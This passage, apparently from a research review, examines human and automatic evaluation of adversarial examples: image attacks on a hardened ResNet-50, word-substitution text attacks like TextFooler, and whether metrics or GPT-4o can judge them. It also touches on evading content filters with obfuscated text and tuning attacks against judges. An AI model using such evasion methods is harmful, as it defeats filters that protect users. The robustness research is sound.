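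This probably overstates the problem. Much of the uncertainty likely comes from participants differing in how well they spot this particular attack, and they can't differ much in spotting something that nobody can see, so the standard error should shrink as attacks improve. The limited number of images is harder to overcome, because an attack that produces only 108 successes provides little information for estimating how much images vary.

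To check whether 50 participants are enough, a researcher could split a set of untouched photographs in two, treat one half as if an attack had altered it, and put both halves through the whole procedure. If this fake attack doesn't pass reliably, the study is too small to certify a real one.

The choice of comparison photographs could also make a good attack look worse than it is. Participants rate altered versions of the photographs the attack succeeded on, but the real photographs come from the entire collection of 2,966. If an attack works best on dim indoor scenes, for example, which people tend to distrust anyway, its images might average 0.2 points below the rest even with no visible alteration. Comparing altered images with the untouched versions of the same photographs would prevent this, as long as no participant saw both. None of this affects the published verdicts, because the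 gaps in ratings are a point or more.

A complete study costs about £215 per attack, including payments to people who fail the checks. That is cheap for research of this kind, but the protocol has not become standard. The 2026 study in *Latent Transfer Attack*, for example, had only eight participants.

### What participants were looking for

Participants read that an image counts as modified if someone has edited it "in any form". The examples included social media filters, greyscale conversion, dead pixels, added or removed objects, and unusually sharp edges. Someone who thinks a slightly grey photograph has been through a phone filter should therefore rate it "definitely modified".

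This definition is sensible for a study that tests whether people notice a change, but much less useful for predicting whether they would become suspicious. People see filtered photographs every day and don't take them for attacks. A low rating for the hue-shift attack could mean that its pictures look fake or that they look like ordinary pictures with a filter.

The study's title and leaderboard also encouraged people to look for edits, so the ratings are best treated as those of alert, briefed inspectors. An attack that passed under these conditions would almost certainly get past a casual viewer, but one that failed might do so too.

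Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that people interpret "modified" differently, and they see the comprehension test as a way to limit this. To avoid misleading participants about what unmodified images look like, they warned them in the instructions about the age, quality and odd lighting of ImageNet's photographs. They also removed photographs with watermarks, coloured borders or obvious filters, which people could reasonably have called modified even without an attack.

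They also list as limitations that the participants' median age was 29, that South Africans were overrepresented, and that nobody could control the screens on which people viewed the images. Ratings differed somewhat between age groups and, in the AdvPP study, with the time of day, but no group's ratings came close to changing a verdict.

### Which images people rated

Fazlija and colleagues had participants rate only images that had fooled the victim model, a version of the widely used image classifier ResNet-50 that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist small norm-bounded changes. They also started from photographs that this model classified correctly with high confidence. To succeed, an attack had to make larger changes than it would against an ordinary classifier, and larger changes are presumably easier to see.

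Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the colour attacks looked more blatant in their dataset than in the sample images from the original papers. They suggest that the earlier researchers may have picked flattering samples, or that the attacks may have had to alter images more to fool the hardened model. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, the study contradicts the original papers' claims about ordinary models less directly than it seems to.

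They defend the choice by arguing that a hardened model makes the test more demanding and resembles a system that someone has tried to secure. Adding a second victim would also have meant generating thousands of new images and paying for new ratings of every attack. As a cheaper check, they looked at whether images that also fooled other classifiers appeared more or less real to people, and found almost no connection. They conclude that the ratings don't merely reflect a quirk of the chosen victim. But all of these images had already fooled the hardened model, so the check can't show how real an attack's images would look if the attacker had only needed to fool an ordinary one. Finding that out would require new images.

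A more basic omission is that Fazlija and colleagues did not ask participants what the images showed, although their own definition requires the label to remain correct. They used Beyer and colleagues' labels to select photographs that contain exactly one ImageNet object, which reduced the problem of images having more than one correct label. But an attack can change what a picture shows, and they did not check what the altered versions showed.

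This matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe the main object in its images as usually rather abstract, so some people may no longer have recognised it. ACA still has the second-smallest gap of the six main attacks, because participants judged only whether each picture looked modified. An attack that replaced every lizard with a flawless photograph of a whistle would pass the equivalence test, even though the model would be right to label each one a whistle.

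## Judging adversarial text

An attacker can sometimes alter a photograph without anyone seeing the difference, but altering a sentence changes at least one character, which a reader with both versions can find. Researchers studying adversarial text therefore usually ask people what the altered text means and how it reads, rather than whether they can see any change. A text can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

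### Why text has no natural norm bound

An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, from 120 to 121, but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Capping the number of words an attacker may replace, the obvious substitute for a norm bound, does not reliably limit changes in meaning. Replacing one word turns "a good film" into "a bad film", while a careful paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a review and keep its meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had readers label altered reviews and found no correlation between the share of altered words and how often readers gave the original label.

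Most attacks that swap words limit the change in meaning. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that related words have vectors pointing in similar directions. They allow a replacement only if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original word's vector is high enough, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Many attacks also compare the original and altered sentences in this way.

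This comparison can go wrong too. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example with a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that two bearded men sit side by side, and the second is "Two men are sitting down." An attack changes the second to "Two women are standing down." The similarity check accepts the change, and the attack counts as a success even though the model now correctly answers that the two sentences contradict each other.

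*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) quotes a review that calls a film a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's output changed from positive to negative. "Sappy" is close to "romantic" in subject but not in tone, and most readers would probably also call the new version negative.

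### Four questions about one sentence

Morris and colleagues adapted Gilmer and colleagues' classification of attackers to text. They require an adversarial example to fool the model and meet whichever constraints apply in the attacker's situation. These constraints concern meaning, grammar, character overlap with the original, and suspicion (whether readers think someone has modified the text). A computer can measure character overlap, so people need to judge only the other three and the label.

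A text's correct label usually stays the same if its meaning does, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

The table shows how the answers can come apart. The verdicts are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

| Change | Same label? | Same meaning? | Grammatical? | Looks unaltered? |
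|---|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic ride" → "sappy motorbike" | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" | Yes | Roughly | Yes | No |
| "far less funny" → "far smaller funny" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "superb acting" → "superb music" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "smaller funny" example comes from the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). At least four of five readers still recognised the review as negative, which the researchers required to keep it.

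### How much of the meaning survives

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that the attack's changes hardly affect meaning. Judges compared original sentences with their altered versions and rated each pair similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average for film reviews was 0.91.

Morris and colleagues suspected that people will call two sentences similar because they share most of their words. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 across three sets of reviews, and an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. On the film reviews alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, which is about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the other study's 0.91. The two studies attacked different models,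 but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) narrowed the question to single substitutions in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. For each of four attacks on BERT, a language model then widely used as the basis for classifiers, they collected 100 substitutions together with the surrounding words. Workers saw the original and altered fragments one above the other, with the changed word highlighted, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The share of substitutions with an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree") was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, and these can differ in meaning from the word they replace.

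An attack usually replaces several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all of them would be acceptable. If $q$ is the share of acceptable substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that replace $i$ words, then

$$\text{share of valid attacks} \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

A TextFooler attack that replaces one word is valid 24% of the time, one that replaces two words about 6%, and one that replaces three about 1%. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, roughly 4% of TextFooler's successes and 1% of BAE's would be valid. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these averages.

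The formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is generous to the attacks because readers who see several changes together are less likely to accept them. That may be true, but acceptable substitutions could also cluster in texts that are easy to paraphrase. With perfect clustering, 24% of TextFooler's two-word attacks would be valid instead of 6%. Nobody in this study rated the complete texts, so the low shares of acceptable single substitutions are better established than the estimate that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid.

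### What stricter limits do to the success rate

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the altered text kept its meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between sentences at 0.98, and rejected any change in which a grammar checker found a new error. They did not change the search procedure. SNLI and MNLI in the table are collections of sentence pairs like the one about the bearded men.

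| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The grammar checker accounted for almost none of this drop. Without it, the rate on short film reviews would have been 11.6% instead of 10.6%, whereas without the limit on word similarity it would have been 52.9%. TextFooler evidently succeeded mostly by substituting words that weren't close synonyms.

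The altered reviews also aroused less suspicion, although no limit addressed this directly. Judges shown a mix of genuine and altered short reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy before the change and 58.8% after it; guessing would give 50%.

The new rates only approximate how often a valid attack exists. Hauser and colleagues object that such high thresholds also exclude many substitutions that people accept. An average rating of 4 also still allows some bad examples. The rates depend on the search method too. When Morris and colleagues gave GeneticAttack's search method the same strict limits, it succeeded 12.0% of the time on the short reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's. It also succeeded more often under the lenient limits, so TextFooler's higher published success rate was due to its looser limits and not to a better search.

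Hauser and colleagues found a loophole in TextFooler's sentence check. After each substitution, TextFooler compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can drift far from the original in small steps that each pass. When the researchers made it compare every version with the original, leaving the thresholds unchanged, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 24.9% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the rates further, to 7.5% and 11.1%.

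Human attackers face a similar trade-off. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people swapped words by hand to fool a classifier, and their success rate dropped to 49% when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. The selection effect seen with synthesised digits also appeared here. Readers judged that 58% of the human-written texts that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that failed. For a machine attack, the figures were 86% and 98%.

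### Five readers per sentence

Wang and colleagues used label judgements to build AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts for testing language models. Workers on Mechanical Turk first had to label at least 17 of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Five workers who passed then labelled each adversarial text, which was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the adversarial examples either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Its appendix gives a different picture, because two automatic filters had removed most of the examples before anyone read them. These are the averages for five word-level attacks on film reviews:

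| What happened to the example | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed because it didn't also fool two other models | 61.5% |
| Removed because it changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0% |
| Removed because fewer than four readers agreed | 8.1% |
| Removed because readers agreed on a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

Readers thus saw about 22% of the examples and rejected just over half of those. On the other four tasks, they rejected 58% to 71% of the examples they saw. These shares are still high but well below 90%.

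Some unaltered text would also fail this test, which requires at least four correct votes out of five. Individual workers labelled unaltered film reviews correctly 89.2% of the time, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of these reviews would fail. On MNLI, where individual accuracy was 80.4%, about a quarter of unaltered examples would fail under the same assumption.

Rejection rates differed greatly by type of attack. Readers rejected 63% of the film reviews that reached them from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which misspells words, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Readers can work out the intended word from a misspelling but not from a wrong synonym. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept examples with typos and bad grammar if the label was clear, so an AdvGLUE text may look very odd even though it has passed a label check.

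TextFooler's success rate on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after Wang and colleagues applied all their filters. This rate is not directly comparable to the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues report for their stricter version, because only Wang and colleagues require each text to fool two other models as well.

### A survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues put all four questions to 378 people, who together judged more than 3,000 film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first saw five genuine and five altered texts, one at a time. They labelled each text positive or negative, said whether it was grammatical, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They also tried to pick out the altered words. They saw altered texts next to their originals only at the end.

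Readers gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the genuine ones. Because they also mislabelled 11% of the genuine texts, the paper's figure of 28% for adversarial examples that people would put in a different class includes some ordinary disagreement. Readers chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, barely better than chance, but 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, not significantly below the rate for genuine texts.

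That 85.9% is far higher than Hauser and colleagues' estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning. Both figures can be roughly right, because a review can lose much of its description of the plot and still be recognisably favourable.

Readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts and 21.4% of the genuine ones. Averaging their accuracy on the two kinds gives 69.5%, almost the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler. Readers suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest.

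The paper also reports that grammatical mistakes don't make a text more suspicious, but its figures, taken at face value, show that they do. Readers were asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?" Those who answered "yes" suspected 44.6% of the texts, and those who answered "no" suspected 73.0%. The reported finding probably comes from reading the answers backwards, as if "yes" meant that the reader had found mistakes.

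The same explanation would account for a second oddity in the results. The paper reports that BERT-Attack has the fewest texts with errors but the most with newly added errors, while CLARE has the most with errors but the fewest with newly added ones. These results are consistent if the first column counts texts without grammatical errors. Readers would then have found only 38.9% of the adversarial texts grammatical, whereas the paper reports that 38.9% contained errors.

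### Grading suspicion from 1 to 5

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 to 5, much like the scales for images. A rating of 1 meant the rater was very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it, and 5 meant the rater was very confident that a computer altered it.

The study used 603 short film reviews and four altered versions of each, 3,015 sentences in all. One attack, by Pruthi and colleagues, introduces typos, while the other three, TextFooler, BAE and a faster variant of GeneticAttack (labelled Alzantot in the paper), replace words. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated sentences one at a time in batches that never contained two versions of the same review. They knew that a computer had altered some of the texts to fool another system, but not that it had altered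 four in five. Most sentences received one rating, and 315 received three.

The last column below, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a text of each kind would be rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine review, with ties counted as half.

| Text | Mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 | More suspicious than a genuine review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2.05 | 17% | 61% | 50% |
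| Alzantot | 2.23 | 22% | 66% | 54% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% | 54% |
| Pruthi (typos) | 2.55 | 30% | 76% | 61% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% | 63% |

Even BAE's average is on the human side of the scale's midpoint of 3. Alzantot and TextFooler did not differ significantly from the genuine reviews, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.07, though this isn't evidence that they are equivalent. A yes-or-no split can hide differences in degree. BAE and the typo attack received nearly the same number of 1s, but BAE received 78 ratings of 5 and the typo attack received 57, so more of BAE's texts were blatantly wrong.

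Tonni and colleagues converted their ratings into yes-or-no answers to compare them with the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, readers suspected 27% of altered texts. If every rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71%, which Tonni and colleagues consider closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But the second split also counts 61% of genuine reviews as suspicious, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. The gap between altered and genuine texts is about 10 percentage points under either split, compared with 39 for Dyrmishi and colleagues. Moving the cut-off can't reconcile the two studies, because Tonni and colleagues' readers were much worse at telling altered texts from genuine ones.

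The contrast is clearest for TextFooler. Readers in the two earlier studies separated its texts from genuine ones with about 70% accuracy, while the comparable figure in the new study is 54%. Dyrmishi and colleagues had people consider each text's sentiment, grammar and clarity before asking whether it had been altered, which probably made them read more closely. Typos in the new study may also have made odd synonyms seem harmless by comparison. Neither explanation has been tested, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why TextFooler and BAE swapped places between the two studies.

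Readers also disagreed a great deal about individual sentences. When three people rated the same sentence, their ratings differed from the median by 0.61 points on average. Tonni and colleagues describe this as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and the maximum of 1.33. However, if the three ratings were drawn at random, in the proportions readers used overall, the average difference would be about 0.70. A single rating is therefore weak evidence of how suspicious a particular sentence is, although averages over hundreds of sentences are still informative.

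In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, Tonni and colleagues told readers that most of the sentences were altered. The attacks ranked in the same order, but the average rating rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for genuine reviews and only from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered ones. The warning apparently made readers more suspicious of all the texts but no better at finding the altered ones.

Finally, they tried to make TextFooler less suspicious. They trained a model to predict the human ratings and had the attack reject any version with a predicted rating above 2.5. For 23 reviews where this lowered the predicted rating, five people per pair chose which of the two altered versions they thought a human had written. The majority preferred the new version in 18 of the 23 pairs, and its mean rating in a separate test was 2.26, compared with 2.61 for the old version. The preferred version could still look unnatural.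 In one pair, people preferred "seems to undertaken silent image representation" to "seems to sues silent image representation" by three votes to two.

### Attacks that rewrite whole passages

The attacks in these studies date mostly from 2018 to 2021 and alter a text one word or character at a time. BAE and BERT-Attack use a language model, but only to suggest words for a gap. Current language models can rewrite an entire review in fluent English, so the success rates and suspicion scores above are a poor guide to what an attacker could do with them.

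Tonni and colleagues leave such attacks to future research. The paraphrasing attacks they considered didn't suit their purpose, and one could turn a social media post into biblical prose. They mention a 2022 attack by Lei and colleagues that rewrites phrases. Readers found its output less grammatical than human writing, but the attack predates current models, which would presumably remove most of the clumsy wording that made earlier attacks noticeable.

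Evaluators would still need to check whether a fluent text keeps its original label and meaning. These checks could matter more when the text is fluent, because a smoothly written review that has become negative gives readers no reason to reread it. The suspicion question may also need rewording. Many people now use language models to polish their writing, so a reader could correctly judge that a computer had altered an honest review.

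### When nobody needs to be fooled

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are impractical where humans are involved, because readers would misread the texts or suspect them. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) disputes the premise that adversarial text must avoid suspicion. Its example, as Tonni and colleagues describe it, is someone trying to get an offensive message past a content filter. The message has to remain offensive, but it doesn't have to look natural. An insult full of digits and stray spaces can still offend readers who recognize that it was spelled that way to evade the filter.

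This objection is convincing for filters on spam and abuse, and Dyrmishi and colleagues partly accept it, writing that the right criteria depend on the use case. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared PDF, whose readers, like the viewers of the pirated boxing match, care only that the content survives. Human judges therefore need to check whether the PDF keeps its meaning, while for the insult it is enough that they judge the label.

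Other attackers do have to pass as ordinary writers. A fake review must get past a website's filter and then persuade customers, and a phishing email must reach the inbox and look plausible to its recipient. To evaluate such attacks, researchers need to measure whether readers find the text suspicious as well as how they label it. A student who wants a plagiarised essay to escape detection also needs correct grammar, at least if the teacher expects it. What counts as suspicious depends on the context. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence nobody would question in a small child's homework could stand out in an academic paper.

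## Whether metrics and models can replace human judges

Human studies cost money, and researchers have to repeat them for every new attack, so many papers report automatic scores instead. In Fazlija and colleagues' comparison, the attack whose images people found most obviously altered scored best on a combination of standard image-quality metrics. GPT-4o, a language model that can process images, came much closer to the human ratings.

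### What the metrics compute

The Fréchet distance compares two whole sets of images. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers, or features, that describe its content. Let $M_t$ and $C_t$ be the mean and covariance of the features of the real images, and $M_q$ and $C_q$ those of the altered ones. The distance, as *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) defines it, is

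$$\lVert M_t - M_q\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C_t + C_q - 2(C_tC_q)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the means of the real and attack images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs. If half of an attack's images have a value of −1 and the other half +1, the mean and standard deviation are the same, so the distance is zero even though the values are distributed very differently. Even a more sensitive distance would describe only the set as a whole, so a researcher couldn't use it to determine whether any one image would pass.

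LPIPS and TOPIQ score individual images by comparing each with its source. LPIPS runs both through a neural network and measures how much their features differ, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. TOPIQ uses features that reflect the image's content to give more weight to the distortions that matter most.

These scores are hard to interpret without reference points. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides some by scoring harmless edits to the same images. Its attack changed the images about as much as cropping them by two pixels and resizing them did, and more than saving them as nearly lossless JPEGs did.

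Like a norm, LPIPS and TOPIQ measure distance from the source image, so an image that has changed completely scores poorly even if it looks real to people who never see the source.

### How the metrics ranked six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues combined eight metrics: three distances between sets of images, the average TOPIQ score, and four measures of how well the altered and real images overlap. For each metric, the best attack got five points and the worst got none. The table lists the attacks from most to least convincing, based on the gap between people's ratings of real and altered images. The image counts are calculated from the published success rates.

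| Attack | Altered images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Combined points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.359 | 17 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 | 11 |
| Hue-shift attack | 422 | 1,329 | 0.458 | 21 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.391 | 21 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.299 | 19 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 0.346 | 31 |

Natural Color Fool won by a wide margin on combined points, and the two attacks that people found most convincing came last. The rank correlation between the combined points and the human ratings is about −0.75, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Six attacks are too few to show that metrics generally tend to rank attacks opposite to people, but the metrics did very badly here.

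The unequal number of images is probably part of the problem. Small samples inflate the Fréchet distance, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) says it usually takes more than 50,000 images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an estimate of about 8.1 from 10,000 images that was still falling towards zero. AdvPP had only 241 images. Ranking the attacks in the table by Fréchet distance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by image count, so an attack may have scored well partly because it succeeded often. *HistoFID* (2026) controls for this bias by matching sample sizes.

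Sample size doesn't explain the whole result, though. Without the Fréchet distance, Natural Color Fool would still lead the hue-shift attack by 26 points to 20. The choice of network also matters. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work by Stein and colleagues in which the Fréchet distance, computed with features from the traditional Inception network, underrated faces from diffusion models compared with human judgement. Fazlija and colleagues used features from a newer network, DINOv2, but this evidently didn't fix the ranking.

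TOPIQ did better than the combined score, but it gave almost the same score to AdvPP and Natural Color Fool. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 metrics on individual images, correlating each metric's scores with people's average ratings. TOPIQ was the most consistent. Its rank correlation was 0.459 for the hue-shift attack but below 0.3 for the other five attacks, including a slightly negative correlation for cAdv.

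Some of these correlations are low because the human averages are noisy. If differences between images account for a share $s$ of the variation in single ratings, then even a perfect metric can correlate with the average of $n$ ratings only up to about

$$\sqrt{\frac{ns}{1+(n-1)s}}$$

If $s$ is 0.2, for example, this ceiling is about 0.54 for Natural Color Fool, which had fewer than two ratings per image, and about 0.85 for AdvPP, which had about ten. TOPIQ's correlation for AdvPP was 0.097, so noise can't be the main reason it was low.

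### GPT-4o as a participant

Fazlija and colleagues turned the instructions they gave participants into a prompt and had GPT-4o rate each image separately on the same scale from −2 to +2. Rating 2,966 images would cost about \$4.90, compared with about \$293 for a human study of one attack. GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating. In the table, an altered image counts as flagged if GPT-4o gave it a negative rating.

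| Attack | Altered images flagged | GPT-4o's rating gap | People's rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| Hue-shift attack | 89% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 89% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 95% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues call GPT-4o only a rough first approximation, but its 29% for AdvPP, which looks like a clear failure, seems mostly to reflect a different threshold. GPT-4o accepted images as real much more readily than people did, and its average rating for real photographs was 1.81, about twice the human average of 0.87. The gaps between its ratings for real photographs and for each attack's images correct for this, and they order the attacks as people did except for DiffAttack. All six gaps are far above the 0.2 points that the equivalence test allows. The shares of accepted and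 flagged images give GPT-4o a $d'$ of at least 1.2 for AdvPP, compared with roughly 0.9 for the participants, so it seems to have told those images apart about as well as people did.

A screen like this can save money by rejecting bad attacks. If a model accepts nearly all real photographs and flags nine in ten altered ones, there is little point in paying people to confirm that the attack is visible. But the screen can't certify a good attack, because people caught all six attacks in the comparison, so it includes no example of one that should pass. A future attack could also leave flaws that people notice and the model misses. GPT-4o's average of 0.50 for AdvPP's images would suggest that they looked more real than altered, but people rated them −0.52.

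### Newer models

GPT-4o is long out of date, and the best models of 2026 are much better at a related task, judging whether a portrait is real or AI-generated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the task that 1,667 adults had done in an earlier study. Each model saw four labelled examples, then judged portraits one at a time. The scores weight real and generated portraits equally.

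People in their twenties averaged 88.5%. None of the 14 models tested in June 2026 clearly beat them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% in July. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real ones fake, which lowered its score to 88.6%. Its $d'$ of 3.4 was still well above the 2.3 of people in their twenties.

Response bias is still a problem when models act as judges. People of every age were close to neutral on average, while Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of the portraits AI-generated and Llama 4 Maverick accepted nearly all of them as real. A model's flagging rate therefore needs a baseline, just as people's fooling rates do. About a quarter of the 19 models' answers also changed at least once when Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different labelled examples, although some of this was ordinary variation between runs.

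A model's explanation doesn't help much in deciding which of its verdicts to trust. When explanations mentioned overly smooth skin, accuracy was 24 percentage points higher than usual on generated portraits but 78 points lower on real ones. Smoothness appeared mostly in explanations of "fake" verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

Small edits to ordinary photographs are harder to detect. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on photographs that an AI editor had changed on request, for example by removing an object. They measured the chance that a detector gives an edited image a higher suspicion score than a real one, so guessing gives 50%. No existing detector scored above 58%. The detectors tested included several general-purpose models, but only fairly small open ones. Specialised detectors scored 99% to 100% after training on this editor's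 images.

The detectors had mostly learned to recognise the editor, and they scored between 41% and 70% on a second editor's versions of the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues then restored the original content in edited images wherever the edit had visibly changed something. One trained detector still told these images from the source photographs 82% of the time. The same detector scored 72% when they instead pasted only the edited patch into the untouched photograph. An editor that regenerates the whole image apparently leaves faint traces everywhere, and the detectors used those more than the edit itself.

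This makes a strong detector less reliable even for rejecting attacks. Diffusion attacks also regenerate the whole image, so a detector might flag all their images because of traces that nobody can see. GPT-4o's rejections were informative partly because people could also easily see those alterations. As models get better than people at detection, failing the screen is weaker evidence that people would notice anything.

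Unlike an ordinary onlooker, a model can also remember the original image. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests models on altered versions of well-known images and concludes that they often rely on their memory of the familiar version instead of the image shown. GPT-5.6 detected 64.1% of the alterations and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.8%. Kimi K3's rate rose from 61.2% on the full image to 81.4% on a crop, but its accuracy on authentic images fell from 92.2% to 74.3%, so it may just have become more likely to call any image altered. ImageNet's photographs have been public for years, so a model might recognise some of those too.

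None of these newer tests used unrestricted adversarial examples. Their results make it likely that a current model would do better than GPT-4o on Fazlija and colleagues' images, but confirming this would require testing one on those images, which are public.

### Confirming labels

A model could also check what an image shows, and it can be given all 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from, which is too many for untrained people. When *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* gave GPT-4o the full list, its answers matched the corrected labels for 82.4% of images, compared with 90.0% for the best conventional classifier.

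GPT-4o was more useful as a second opinion. When it disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators looked at the image again, with the competing labels shown anonymously. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* cites the other half as evidence that such models are far from a reliable replacement, and recommends using people and models together.

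How often a model agrees with people depends heavily on the model and the task. In *VETO* (2026), five people and two models judged whether an AI editor had made the requested change in each of 300 images. Gemini agreed with the human majority 87.0% of the time and Qwen 71.9%. Splitting the prompt into four separate questions raised Gemini's agreement slightly but lowered Qwen's to 56.5%.

Gemini's agreement with the majority can't be compared directly with the 82.1% agreement between pairs of participants, because a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. If each person gives the correct verdict with probability $a$, independently of the others, two people agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Setting this to 0.821 gives $a \approx 0.90$, so Gemini was probably slightly worse than a typical participant.

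Some judging tasks are much easier than checking altered images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a model that marked answers to questions about images agreed with people on 99.0% of 300 items. But that model was given the correct answer, while a judge checking an altered image has to determine whether the original answer is still correct.

### Attacks tuned to the judge

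A metric or model can also stop being a good judge once attackers optimise against it. Suppose its score is the sum of an image's true realism and an independent error, with equal variance. An attacker makes 100 versions of an image and keeps the one with the highest score. That version will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but about half of that lead will be error. An attack that follows the judge's gradients can make error a larger share of the lead, because it searches for errors directly.

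In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) substantially reduced the Fréchet distance without making the images any better. They did this by matching how often an ImageNet classifier's top guesses appeared in the generated and real sets. They also describe how this kind of mismatch can happen by accident, as when a generator that used a network pretrained on ImageNet reached a distance comparable to StyleGAN2's but people rated its images worse.

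Some attacks limit a perceptual metric directly, so a good score on that metric shows only that the limit worked. Optimising an attack against a model of human judgement is fine as long as new participants judge the results, as they did for Tonni and colleagues' less suspicious version of TextFooler.

### Judges that share the victim's mistakes

Adversarial examples often fool models they weren't made for, and they may also fool a model used as a judge. If the judge is used to classify the object and makes the same mistake as the victim model, the true label will appear to have changed, and a valid attack will count as a failure. If the judge is used to detect alterations and misses one, the attack will seem more convincing than it is.

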